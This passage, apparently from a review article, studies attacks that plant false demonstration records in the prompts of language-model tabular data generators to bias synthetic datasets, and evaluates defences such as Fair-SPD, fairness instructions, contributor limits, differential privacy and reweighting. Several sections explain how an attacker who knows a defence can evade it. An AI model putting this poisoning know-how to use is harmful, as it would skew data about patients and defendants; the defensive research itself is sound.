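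This is a form of leave-one-out context attribution, which measures how a model's output changes when part of the prompt is missing. The direct method takes one evaluation per part. For long prompts, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm in which the number of evaluations depends on the accuracy required, not the prompt's length. It assumes that the output changes smoothly as parts of the prompt are gradually removed, and it needs access to the model's internals. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. With four hospitals, generating the data four more times is simpler.

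Liaw and colleagues measure a single number for each deletion, such as the probability of a given response. An operator who runs the generator locally could similarly write most of a woman's record and read the probability that the model completes it with a high income. This would be less noisy than counting generated rows, but the result would apply only to the records tried.

Removing one contributor's records at a time can miss an attack by several contributors. Suppose a prompt contains three genuine records of women from the target group, all with low incomes, and two attackers each plant 12 records of women from that group with high incomes. The group's high-income rate in the prompt is then 24 out of 27, or 89%. Removing one attacker's records lowers it only to 12 out of 15, or 80%, while removing both attackers' records lowers it to zero. Testing every pair of contributors would reveal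 this, but with 20 contributors there are 190 pairs.

The test also can't distinguish an attacker from an honest contributor whose records are unusual. A clinic for young people with diabetes would change the output in the same way as the attacker's hospital, so the operator has to check the suspect records against their source before removing them.

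## Defences that change the prompt

An operator who suspects manipulation but can't tell which records are false can still change the prompt so that the false records do less damage. Recasens and colleagues tested five such changes. Four delete some of the demonstrations before generation, and the fifth adds a sentence about fairness. None requires access to the generator's parameters or to any records beyond the 80 in the prompt, so an operator can also use them with a commercial model.

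An invented prompt illustrates how they differ. It contains 56 genuine records, 20 from the target group and 36 from everyone else. A quarter of each group has the positive label (5 of 20 and 9 of 36). An attacker adds 24 positive records from the target group. This raises the target group's positive rate to 66% (29 of 44), while the others' rate stays at 25%.

### Deleting records, or adding an instruction

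The simplest defence keeps a random subset of the records. If the operator keeps 56 of the 80, about 17 of them will be false, so the injection rate is still about 0.3 and the gap between the groups is still about 41 points. Any benefit can only come from the shorter prompt. If the generator's prior is worth 27 records, as in an earlier example, the propagation slope falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Random deletion is mainly useful as a control, because it shows how much of another method's effect comes from having fewer records.

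To get equal group counts, the operator keeps the same number of randomly chosen records from each group, here 28. This lowers the false share only slightly, from 30% to about 27%, and leaves each group's label rate roughly unchanged. It can raise the false share if the target group is small. Suppose only 3 of the 56 genuine records belong to that group, and the attack adds 24 false ones, bringing it to 27. An operator who keeps 27 records from each group then deletes 26 genuine records and no false ones, which raises the false share to 44%.

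The correlation filter looks at features instead of counts. For each feature j, the operator calculates a weight ρⱼ that combines three measures of how closely the feature is related to the protected attribute. Each record i then gets a score

sᵢ = Σⱼ ρⱼ |zᵢⱼ|

where zᵢⱼ is the record's value for that feature, measured in standard deviations from the average. The operator deletes the records with the highest scores, for example the top 10%. With 80 records that is only eight, so at least 16 of the 24 false ones remain. The score also favours the attacker, because it is highest for records with unusual values and the planted records have moderate ones.

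The fairness instruction deletes nothing and, for Compas, tells the generator to assign the positive label to all races equally often. Each call produces only two rows, so the model can't check whether the whole dataset is balanced. The published prompt for this defence also omits the usual request to mirror the examples, so the test may have changed two things at once.

### Fair-SPD by hand

The fifth defence, Fair-SPD, deletes records until the two groups' label rates in the prompt are nearly equal:

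1. Calculate the prompt's SPD.
2. For each record, calculate what the SPD would be without it.
3. Delete the record whose removal brings the SPD closest to zero.
4. Repeat until the SPD is within a tolerance ε, which was 0.02 in the main comparison.

This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best single step each time without looking ahead. In the invented prompt, deleting a positive record from the target group narrows the gap by 0.79 percentage points, compared with 0.71 for deleting a negative record from the others. The algorithm therefore deletes a target-group positive, and it makes the same choice at every later step.

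| Records deleted | Target group's label rate | Others' label rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 of 44 (66%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 41 points |
| 12 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 28 points |
| 23 | 6 of 21 (29%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 4 points |
| 24 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 0 |

After 24 deletions, the label rates return to their original values, but most of the remaining positives are false. SPD depends only on a record's group and label, so deleting any of the 29 positives in the target group changes it by the same amount. If the operator chooses among them at random, about four of the five that remain are planted (5 × 24/29 = 4.1), and there is a 36% chance that all five are. The generator then learns what a positive member of the group looks like mostly from the attacker's records.

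Recasens and colleagues found that, on Compas with Granite-8B, Fair-SPD kept the disparity in the synthetic data fairly stable as the injection rate rose, but the classifier's disparity could still increase. They suggest that the injected bias spreads through relationships among several features, and that equal label rates don't remove those relationships.

The result also depends on how the code breaks ties, and many programs pick the first of several equal values. If the attacker's records come last in the file, such a program deletes the five genuine positives and then 19 of the planted ones, so every positive left is false. If the attacker's records come first, it deletes exactly the 24 planted ones. The operator should at least shuffle the records before running the algorithm.

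### When Fair-SPD deletes the honest records

Changing one label in the example above changes which records the algorithm deletes. If 10 of the other 36 records are positive instead of 9, deleting an honest negative from that group narrows the gap very slightly more than deleting a target-group positive. The algorithm then deletes 21 honest records, all negatives from the other group, and stops when 10 of the remaining 15 are positive. Both groups now have a label rate of about 66%, so the SPD is close to zero, but all 24 false records are still in the prompt and make up 41% of its records.

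The same thing happens with proportions like those in Compas. Suppose 15 of 28 African-American people and 11 of 28 others reoffend in the genuine records, and the attacker adds false records of 24 African-American reoffenders. The algorithm deletes the records of 13 people from the other group who did not reoffend, but none of the false records. The attack raises the share of reoffenders in the prompt to 63%, and the deletions raise it further, to 75%.

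These outcomes follow from the published formula, which considers every record in the prompt for deletion. The study does not report them, and its code may behave differently. An SPD of zero can mean that Fair-SPD has repaired the target group or that it has distorted the other group to match, so users should log which records it deletes and compare each group's label rate before and after.

### What the defences achieved

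Recasens and colleagues compared the five defences at π = 0.3, using three generators and two datasets. The next table gives the disparity of a random forest's predictions about real people. As in the study's other tables, a negative value means the target group gets the positive label more often. The values for clean prompts come from the main experiments.

| Prompt | Granite-8B, Adult | Granite-8B, Compas | Mixtral-8x7B, Adult | Mixtral-8x7B, Compas | Qwen-70B, Adult | Qwen-70B, Compas |
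|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.34 |
| Attacked, no defence | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Random subset | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.39 |
| Equal group counts | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.41 |
| Correlation filter | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.42 |
| Fair-SPD | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.14 | +0.01 | −0.36 |
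| Fairness instruction | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Fair-SPD reduced the size of the disparity in all six cases, and the forest's macro F1 stayed within about 0.03 of its value without a defence. The best result was for Granite on Compas, where the disparity fell from −0.32 to −0.12, the same as with clean prompts.

However, deleting the same number of records at random reduced that disparity to −0.16. The difference between −0.12 and −0.16 is about the size of the reported error margins. Across the six cases, Fair-SPD reduced the absolute disparity by an average of 0.10 and random deletion by 0.05, so roughly half the apparent benefit may have come from the shorter prompt or from chance. Equal group counts and the correlation filter did no better on average than random deletion. But Fair-SPD beat random deletion in every case, by 0.03 to 0.12, which suggests that its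 choice of records helps.

A smaller disparity also isn't always better, so here too the right comparison is with clean output, not with zero. With Mixtral on Adult, the attack barely changed the forest's disparity (from −0.16 to −0.17), yet Fair-SPD moved it to −0.10. In three of the six cases, Fair-SPD left the disparity further from its clean value than the attack had, though in one of these, Mixtral on Compas, it ended up close to the −0.13 of a forest trained on real data.

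Equal label rates in the prompt did not produce equal rates in the generated data either. Fair-SPD brought every prompt's SPD to within 0.02 of zero, but the disparity in Granite's Adult data shrank only from −0.48 without a defence to −0.41, and in Qwen's Compas data from −0.72 to −0.61. Editing the examples does not remove Qwen's own tendency to exaggerate the racial gap.

### The effect on errors

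The equal-opportunity gap, the difference between the groups' true positive rates, often grew when the disparity shrank.

| Generator and dataset | Gap with no defence | Gap with Fair-SPD | Gap with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B, Adult | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Granite-8B, Compas | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Adult | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Compas | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
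| Qwen-70B, Adult | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-70B, Compas | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

With Qwen on Adult, Fair-SPD brought the statistical parity difference (SPD) from −0.12 to 0.01, but the equal-opportunity gap grew from 0.09 to 0.36 because the classifier had become much better at finding high earners in one group than in the other. An operator who measured only SPD would count this as the defence's best result.

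The instruction's most striking result, with Qwen on Compas, is misleading because the forest trained on the synthetic data probably gave almost everyone the same label. The disparity went from −0.43 to −0.05 and the equal-opportunity gap almost disappeared, but the forest's macro F1 was only 0.39, down from 0.56 in the main experiments. Random guessing scores about 0.50 on Compas, and a classifier that gives everyone the same label scores about 0.35. Such a classifier has no disparity because it treats everyone identically, whatever their records.

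The instruction worked better with Granite, where it cut the disparity about as much as Fair-SPD did, with little or no loss of F1. With Mixtral on Adult, it slightly increased the disparity and lowered F1 from 0.71 to 0.66.

### Why one instruction doesn't suit every model

Subah tested fairness instructions for generating Compas data, with no attacker involved. Each prompt contained 40 examples and one of six instructions. The thesis names GPT-4o as the generator, but its listed settings are for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the gap between African-American and white people's reoffending rates in the generated data, then the results for a decision tree trained on that data.

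| Instruction | Gap in the data | Gap in predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.212 | 60.8% |
| Give both races an equal chance of the positive label | 0.141 | 0.148 | 52.3% |
| Equalise true and false positive rates | 0.072 | 0.086 | 54.4% |
| Give people with the same features the same outcome | 0.072 | 0.110 | 55.2% |
| Generate outcomes independently of race | 0.037 | 0.086 | 54.1% |
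| Be fair and impartial in general terms | 0.032 | 0.029 | 51.7% |

The table omits a sixth instruction, on equal true positive rates, which gave similar results to the one on both error rates.

The instruction closest to the one Recasens and colleagues used did not improve the data, while a vague appeal to fairness nearly closed the gap. The vague version also produced the least accurate tree, which was right less often than simply predicting that nobody would reoffend, a prediction that is correct for about 53% of the people in this version of Compas. The fairness prompts used examples balanced by race and label, whereas the comparison without an instruction used randomly chosen ones. Balanced examples alone made almost no difference to the gap (0.130), so they don't explain the improvement.

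Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, found a similar problem when language models classified people instead of generating records. Instructions such as to ignore sex, or to give women and men the positive label at the same rate, helped some models but not others. The researchers then had a language model write and revise the instruction over 100 rounds, using each version's measured results. For Mixtral on the Adult dataset, the ratio of the lower group's rate of positive labels to the higher group's rose from 0.51 to 0.95, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%.

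An operator could search for an instruction in the same way, but the search would take far more work for generation, because testing each version means creating a new dataset. The published ratios are also somewhat optimistic, because Cherepanova and colleagues used the test set itself to find the instructions with the best parity. In generation, the examples may also weaken the instruction's effect, since they outweighed stated probabilities in the coin experiments.

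### Genuine differences between groups

Both Fair-SPD and the instruction aim for equal label rates, which is wrong when the groups really differ. Suppose an untampered prompt describes 40 young adults, 10 with diabetes, and 40 older people, 20 with diabetes. Fair-SPD deletes 13 of the 20 older diabetics to bring the older group's rate down to the young group's. The overall diabetes rate in the prompt falls from 38% to 25%.

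Predicting high earners at the same rate in two groups can also force error rates to differ between them. Suppose one group of 100 people has 45 high earners and another has 25. A classifier that labels 25 people in each group as high earners, all correctly, has an SPD of zero. It finds every high earner in the second group but only 56% of those in the first. This may partly explain Qwen's result on Adult.

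An attacker can also evade Fair-SPD when the groups' real rates differ. If 64 genuine records show diabetes in 8 of 32 young adults and 16 of 32 older people, adding 16 young diabetics doubles the young group's rate from 25% to 50%, the same as the older group's. The SPD is then zero, so Fair-SPD deletes nothing.

The operator could correct the rate of diabetes in each group by setting separate targets, 25% for the young and 50% for the old, instead of aiming for a gap of zero. This would mean deleting the records of 16 of the 24 young diabetics and leaving the older group alone. About five of the eight remaining records of young diabetics would still be false, so the profile would not be corrected. Separate targets also require a reliable outside estimate of both rates. Aiming only for the real gap of 25 points would work less well. The algorithm would delete the records of 11 healthy older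 people, because that widens the gap faster than removing young diabetics, and it would keep every false record.

People can disagree about whether a gap is genuine. Subah argues that the labels in Compas are biased against African-American people, so a model that corrects for this bias will look inaccurate when tested against those labels. The thesis therefore also tests classifiers on held-out synthetic data. This test can show whether the generated data is fair by its own labels, but not whether it describes real people, and a dataset built from poisoned examples could pass.

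### Attackers who know the defence

Recasens and colleagues tested the defences against an attacker who did not adapt to them. An attacker who knows that the operator uses Fair-SPD can avoid changing the SPD. In the first example, a quarter of the target group's 20 genuine records were positive. If the attacker plants 24 records, 6 positive and 18 negative, the group's rate stays at 25% and Fair-SPD never starts. More than half of the group's records would then carry feature values that the attacker chose. Those values could teach a classifier to associate the wrong features with a positive label.

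An operator who balances labels by race alone or by gender alone will also miss a crossed pattern like the one described earlier, which favours Black women and white men. Running Fair-SPD on all four combinations of race and gender would catch it, but with 80 records each combination has about 20, so deleting a few changes that combination's rate considerably.

An attacker can satisfy a requirement for equal group counts just as easily. Planting 12 positive examples in the target group and 12 negative examples outside it leaves the difference in group sizes unchanged, but raises the positive rate in the target group and lowers it outside.

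### Choosing examples for fair classification

The idea of choosing demonstrations for fairness comes from research on classification. The results there are more encouraging, though they conflict on whether using equal numbers of demonstrations from each group helps.

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, found that using only examples from the minority group made predictions fairer than using equal numbers from each group. On the Adult dataset, with women as the minority, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in positive predictions between women and men was 0.223 with no examples, 0.169 with equal numbers of women and men, and 0.158 with women only. In both sets of examples, half the people had high incomes.

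Hu and colleagues then developed a search for better examples. It clusters the records in each combination of group and label, keeps those nearest the centre of each cluster, and tests small sets of them on labelled validation data. Records from sets that give accurate and fair predictions become more likely to appear in the next round. When all eight examples were records of women, the search reduced the gap from 0.152 with randomly chosen records to 0.066 and raised accuracy from 75% to 78%.

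*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) reports experiments on eight datasets, in which using equal numbers of examples from each group made only a marginal difference. The researchers also tested a correlation remover, which alters features to make them less related to the protected attribute, whereas the correlation filter deletes records. The remover often made predictions less fair, and on one income dataset the gap between groups nearly doubled. Its alterations depended on each person's group, so they left a pattern that TabPFN could use to identify the group with 100% accuracy. When the researchers altered only the context rows and not the test rows, accuracy at guessing the group on the income dataset fell to 54%, and predictions became fairer than with no alteration.

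In the best method tested, a separate model predicts each record's protected attribute from its other features, and the operator discards the records where that prediction is confident. On the Adult dataset, this reduced TabPFN's gap in positive predictions between groups from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%.

This method could let some planted records through. A false Compas record with a moderate criminal history might be hard to assign to a race, so the filter would keep it. The researchers set aside 20% of each dataset to train the model that guesses the group. A user with 80 records would have only 16 for this training.

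Cherepanova and colleagues chose examples separately for each person. To classify a woman, they showed the model the women most similar to her and varied how many of those examples had positive labels. With Llama 3 8B on Adult, more positive examples for women led the model to label a larger share of women as high earners, until that share exceeded the men's. Randomly chosen examples showed no such trend. Improving parity again made other results worse in some cases. With Mistral-7B on a census income dataset, the ratio of positive rates rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but the ratio for equalized odds, where 1 is also ideal, fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

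### What changes when the model generates records

A generator shown only examples of women is likely to produce a dataset of mostly women, whereas a classifier shown the same examples still has to classify the same people as before. If half of the women in the examples have high incomes, about half of the generated women may too, which is double the share of high earners in the real Adult data. Examples that make a classifier fairer can therefore make a synthetic dataset less accurate.

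A generator has no particular person to find similar examples for. The closest equivalent is to write a separate prompt for each group, using only that group's examples, and choose the mix of labels in each prompt. This would give the operator direct control over each group's label rate, provided they know what it should be. But the examples could still contain feature values chosen by an attacker.

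Scoring candidate examples is also harder when the model generates data. Hu and colleagues could directly compare the predictions made with each set of examples to known labels. The operator of a generator would have to produce a dataset from each set, train a classifier on it and test that classifier on labelled records of real people.

Some researchers build fairness directly into generation. *FairTabGen* (2025) uses GPT-4o with fairness and structural constraints to generate health records from less than 1% of the source data, and reports fairer data with comparable performance. Zhang and colleagues describe FairCauseSyn, which combines example records with constraints on how the protected attribute may causally affect the outcome. Both aim to correct bias in the source data or the model. A system that works well with a few skewed but genuine records could still fail when an attacker has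 written a third of the records, so operators should test it with planted records before relying on it.

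## Defences in the supply of examples and after generation

An operator who can control how records reach the prompt, or correct the generated rows, has more defences available than one who can only edit the prompt. Most of these defences come from research on security, privacy or ordinary bias, not on planted demonstrations.

### Write access and logs

The easiest protection is to let fewer people change the file or database that supplies the demonstrations. Alparslan recommends read-only access for everyone who doesn't need to record cases. The same restriction should cover the code that assembles the prompt, because anyone who can edit that code can also choose which records the model reads.

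Alparslan also recommends logging the context behind each prediction, along with its source and the state of the software that assembled it. For a generator, the log would link each generated row to its prompt, and each prompt to its records and their contributors. For a dataset of 5,000 rows from 250 prompts, the log needs only 250 lists of 80 record numbers, plus a permanent copy of the records. Evidence of a false record would then remain even if the attacker later deleted it, which may deter some people.

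The log also helps with repairs. Suppose 24 of the 1,000 records in a database turn out to be false, and each prompt contained 80 records drawn at random. About 13% of the prompts contained none of the false records, so the operator can keep the rows from those prompts and regenerate the rest. The operator can also compare rows from prompts that happened to contain many of one person's records with rows from prompts that contained few. This gives a rough version of the leave-one-out test without generating anything new. Neither use works if every prompt contains the same 80 records.

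In Alparslan's classification experiments, one check searched the context for exact copies of the row about to be classified. It found every planted row and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean rows. This check doesn't apply to generation, because there is no target row to copy.

The EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect attacks on the training data and input data of high-risk systems. Alparslan leaves it to lawyers to decide whether a model's context is training data or input data. The question may matter less for generators, because the generated rows seem to meet the Act's definition of training data once someone trains a classifier on them.

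### Limits on each contributor

If 20 people contribute four records each, one attacker supplies 5% of the examples in the prompt. By the rough estimate given earlier, that is too little to shift a large group's label rate much. But an attacker with six accounts can supply 24 of the 80 records, the same 30% share as in the main experiments. The four-record limit therefore has to apply to identities that are hard to fake, such as verified employees or hospitals with signed contracts.

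A limit on the whole prompt can still leave a small group exposed, such as the three married American women in the earlier example. The operator can add a second limit, for example that no contributor may supply more than a quarter of any group's records. That limit would allow the attacker one record in this example.

### Separate prompts for separate contributors

The operator can also give each contributor a separate prompt and compare the results. In this invented example, five hospitals each have their own prompt, and the attacker works at hospital E.

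| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes rate among generated young patients | 18% | 20% | 21% | 24% | 85% |

If each prompt produces the same number of young patients, pooling all the rows gives the mean, 33.6%. Without hospital E it would be 20.8%. Separating the prompts makes the attack easy to spot but leaves the bias in the average. The median is 21%, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is 21.7%.

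The median stays within the range of the honest hospitals as long as attackers control fewer than half of the prompts. This only works if each contributor's records stay together. If the operator shuffles 80 records, 24 of them false, into four prompts of 20, each prompt contains about six false records and the median is as skewed as the mean.

Separate prompts are also shorter, so the generator relies more on its prior. If the prior is worth 27 records, as in an earlier example, the propagation slope is 0.75 for a prompt of 80 records, 0.43 for 20 and 0.13 for four. Giving each of 20 contributors a separate prompt would limit the attacker to one prompt, but the output would barely reflect anyone's records.

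An honest clinic for young people with diabetes would look like an attacker here, as it would in the leave-one-out test. If hospital E is such a clinic, 33.6% is the correct rate for the five hospitals' patients, and the median is about 13 points too low. If its records prove false, the operator still has to drop its rows or reweight the dataset, because calculating the median doesn't change the data.

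In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) run several prompts in parallel and take the median of their next-token statistics instead of the average. They also cluster the source examples by similarity, which improves the text when the topics are mixed and makes the prompts' next-token statistics more similar. They designed the method for privacy, and clustering could help an attacker who plants records. Planted records resemble one another, so they might fill most of the prompts in one cluster and determine its median.

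### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the output. Its usual purpose is to protect the person whom the record describes, but the limit applies equally to a record that an attacker wrote. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from D′ is in S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stricter limit. The guarantee is "pure" when δ = 0.

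Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, write synthetic examples under this guarantee, one token at a time:

1. Choose a label, draw records with that label at random, and divide them among separate prompts. For DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia topics, there are 40 prompts with two records each.
2. Add the text written so far to every prompt, and get the model's next-token probabilities from each.
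3. Average the probabilities, add random noise, and pick the token with the highest result.
4. Draw new records and repeat until the text is complete.

A false record can enter only one of the 40 prompts at each step, so it can change a token's average probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the noise helps hide that change. The examples remained useful in tests. When sorting questions by type, a small GPT-3 model got 50.7% right with four examples generated at ε = 1, compared with 50.6% without privacy protection and 35.4% with no examples.

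Applying the definition of pure differential privacy m times shows that an attacker who changes m records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(mε). The last column below shows how likely an outcome could become if it had a 5% chance with clean records, such as a diabetes rate above 40% in the young group.

| Records changed | ε | Largest factor | A 5% chance could become |
|---|---|---|---|
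| 3 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 6.7% |
| 24 | 0.1 | 11 | 55% |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 100% |
| 24 | 1 | 26 billion | 100% |

The same factor applies to the expected label rate. With three false records at ε = 0.1, an expected rate of 20% could rise to at most 27%. With 24 false records at ε = 1, the guarantee sets no useful limit, although the real effect might be small.

These limits assume that ε covers the whole dataset, not just one row. Tang and colleagues avoid additional privacy loss with each row by writing a few private examples once and reusing them. Any number of rows can then be generated from those examples without further privacy loss, but four examples convey much less than 80 records. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, instead generate thousands of examples directly, where earlier work of this kind had produced fewer than ten. They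 avoid privacy loss on tokens that a model can predict without the sensitive data, and found this particularly effective for structured data. In a JSON record, these tokens probably include the brackets and column names.

Small datasets are a harder problem. Drawing a small random fraction γ of the records at each step strengthens the guarantee, from ε to

ε′ = ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

The datasets that Tang and colleagues used had between 835 and 40,000 records per class. Drawing 80 of 40,000 records reduces an ε of 1 to about 0.003 per step. An operator who has two classes of 40 records each and draws 20 of the 40 reduces it only to 0.62, and so would have to add far more noise.

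Their main results also use δ = 1/n, where n is the number of private records. With 80 records, that adds about 4 percentage points to the limit for three changes at ε = 0.1. They offer a version with δ = 0, but its privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

Tang and colleagues tested their method against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the prompt. With the private examples, the attack did no better than guessing. They report no comparable test with false records. The mathematical limit also holds for false records, but the actual size of their effect is unknown.

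Under this method, the operator chooses each label, so an attacker can't change the overall label rate. But the attacker could still raise the young group's share of diagnoses by planting records of young people among those labelled diabetic. The limit applies equally to all records, so three genuine records of young diabetics are guaranteed no more influence than three invented ones.

### Correcting the label rates

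Recasens and colleagues mention filtering, reweighting and rejecting the generated records but leave them for future work. The arithmetic is simple if the operator has a reliable rate for the group. For example, if 500 of 1,000 generated young patients have diabetes but the rate in a trusted sample is 25%, the generated rate is twice the trusted rate.

With reweighting, the operator keeps every row and gives each diabetic a weight of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. The uneven weights reduce precision to about that of 800 equally weighted rows. With rejection, the operator keeps all 500 people without diabetes and a random third of the diabetics, which leaves 667 rows. Rejection works with any classifier, including those that don't accept weights, but restoring the dataset to its full size takes more calls to the model.

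Like Fair-SPD, both methods leave the attacker's glucose and body-mass values in place, and they are only as good as the trusted rate.

Setting the rates before generation is even easier. A few lines of code can draw each record's group and label at the trusted rates, and the prompt then specifies those values for the record. This avoids relying on the language model to sample from stated probabilities, which language models do poorly.

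Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models to sample better, using requests for one random number from a named distribution. The error on kinds of distribution left out of the training fell by a median factor of two to four, though some models got worse at arithmetic. This training is most useful for requests such as "tell me a random city", where nobody can list all the valid answers in advance, and is unnecessary for yes-or-no labels. The training prompts contained no demonstrations, and a model that samples more faithfully might also follow a skewed prompt more faithfully.

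Another approach redraws the labels. *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees instead of a language model and generates the columns one after another, with the label last. Each leaf of the final tree has a probability of a positive label. The method selects the leaves where a change would reduce the gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy, then moves their probabilities towards the opposite label. At a setting of 0.3, an 80% chance of a positive label drops to 62%. The method can produce 10,000 rows with ten features in about a second on an ordinary processor. But like Fair-SPD, it aims for equal rates even where groups really differ, and trees trained on poisoned records would also learn the planted features.

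### Curating the rows by how a classifier learns them

Curation can remove individual rows that reweighting would keep. CLLM discards generated rows whose labels a classifier confidently rejects throughout its training. If the classifier is trained on the same 80 records the generator used, it will also learn the planted pattern, and CLLM will keep the rows that match it. The operator would have to train the classifier on trusted records, and even then plausible false rows might pass.

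In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) apply a similar idea to generated text. They train a model on the data and track the probability it gives to each example's label. The average of this probability over training is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability. High confidence with low variability marks an example as easy, low confidence with low variability marks it as hard, and high variability marks it as ambiguous.

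Rows produced by an attack on a subgroup could look easy on this scale. If most generated young patients have diabetes and similar blood values, a classifier will learn that pattern quickly, so keeping the easy rows would preserve the attack. Keeping only the hard rows would favour ordinary labelling errors. An operator could instead compare how easily the classifier learns each group, and investigate any group that has become much easier to learn than it was with clean demonstrations.

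### Retraining the generator

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, reduce bias in the generator itself. They divide the columns into protected attributes, such as race and gender, advantaged features, such as income and education, and the rest. They then minimise

I(protected; advantaged) + β × KL(original‖new)

The first term, mutual information, measures how much information the protected attributes carry about the advantaged features, and is zero when the two are independent. The second term keeps the new generator close to the original, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

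In the version called UDF-DPO, the generator writes rows and scores each one by how much its race and gender help to predict its income and education. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to prefer rows where they help less, and the process repeats with new rows. UDF-MIX leaves the model's parameters alone and mixes two probabilities when it generates the advantaged features:

λ × overall probability + (1 − λ) × probability given the group

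If 30% of all people and 50% of one group have high incomes, λ = 0.75 brings the group's rate to 35%. A small network learns λ for each group, and the operator can change the balance between fairness and fidelity without retraining.

Both methods cover combinations of protected attributes, so they could in principle remove the crossed pattern described earlier. But Li, Liu and colleagues tested them on the fine-tuned generator GReaT, against bias already in its training data. In a prompted generator, the bias arrives with each new prompt, so fine-tuning on earlier output may not stop a later attack. UDF-MIX could act on each prompt if the operator can read the model's probabilities, but the overall probability it mixes in would already reflect the attacker's records.

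### Asking the model for a script instead of rows

*Creation begins with understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabSSD, a method that sends no records to the language model. Software on the operator's computer fits decision trees that predict columns from one another, then sends the model a summary of their rules. The model writes a Python program to generate the data. The software collects ten of these programs, tests them locally for fidelity, privacy and speed, and keeps the best. Across 12 datasets, TabSSD had the best average rank among ten methods on six measures.

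A person can read the program and change it. For the Adult dataset, the researchers show an edit that stops the program from using sex to predict occupation and adjusts income rates by group. A hospital could find the line that sets the diabetes rate for young adults and replace the number with a trusted one.

TabSSD makes the false rates in poisoned records visible, but it doesn't remove the attack by itself, since trees fitted to those records reproduce the same rates. It is less clear whether TabSSD suits 80 records, because the model doesn't receive the real column names and so can't use information from its training about glucose or age. That information is the main reason to use a language model when data is scarce.

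### What the tests covered

No published study appears to have tested any of the methods in this table against planted demonstrations.

| Method | What the tests covered |
|---|---|
| Private few-shot generation | Accuracy with the private examples, and membership inference |
| Medians across prompts | Text quality and privacy cost |
| Curation (CLLM) | Ordinary errors in generated rows |
| TabFairGDT, UDF-DPO and UDF-MIX | Bias already present in the real data |
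| Calibration training | Sampling from distributions named in the prompt |
| TabSSD | Fidelity, usefulness and privacy, with an example of editing out ordinary bias |

This may reflect how researchers generally evaluate synthetic tables. For tabular data, Zhang and colleagues list measures of validity, fidelity, diversity, utility, privacy and fairness, but none of robustness. They do list robustness measures for reasoning problems and for semi-structured data such as graphs and logs.

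### An order of choices for a small hospital

Suppose a hospital has 80 diabetes records, which several employees entered, and a trusted sample of 40 other patients aged 21 to 30, ten of whom have diabetes. It has too few records for differential privacy or for separate prompts, and methods that equalise groups would erase the real effect of age. It could proceed in this order:

1. **Check all 80 records against the original charts.** At five minutes each, this takes less than seven hours. Someone other than the person who entered the record should do it. This catches invented records without discarding half the genuine ones, as the outlier filter did.
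2. **Choose the records by a fixed rule,** such as every eligible patient from certain months. Otherwise, an employee could skew the prompt by picking genuine records.
3. **Lock the checked file and log every prompt.** Only the person responsible for the pipeline should be able to change the file or the code that reads it.
4. **Set age groups and diagnoses by code.** The trusted sample suggests a diabetes rate of 25% for young patients, but with 40 records the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. A published rate for a similar population is better if one exists. Otherwise, the hospital can generate data at 14%, 25% and 40% and see whether the classifier's predictions change enough to matter.
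5. **Compare the other features with the trusted records.** Ten diabetics are enough to reveal only large differences in glucose or weight, so a doctor should also look at the generated group as a whole. A matching diabetes rate is no evidence here, because the hospital set it.
6. **Repeat the process with 20 planted records in a copy of the file,** skipping the chart check. The code fixes the diagnoses, so a change in predictions for young patients that exceeds the normal variation between runs would have to come from the planted feature values.
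7. **Train a second classifier on the 80 checked records alone.** The hospital can test both classifiers on later patients whose diagnoses it has confirmed. If the synthetic data brings no clear improvement, the hospital should leave it out.
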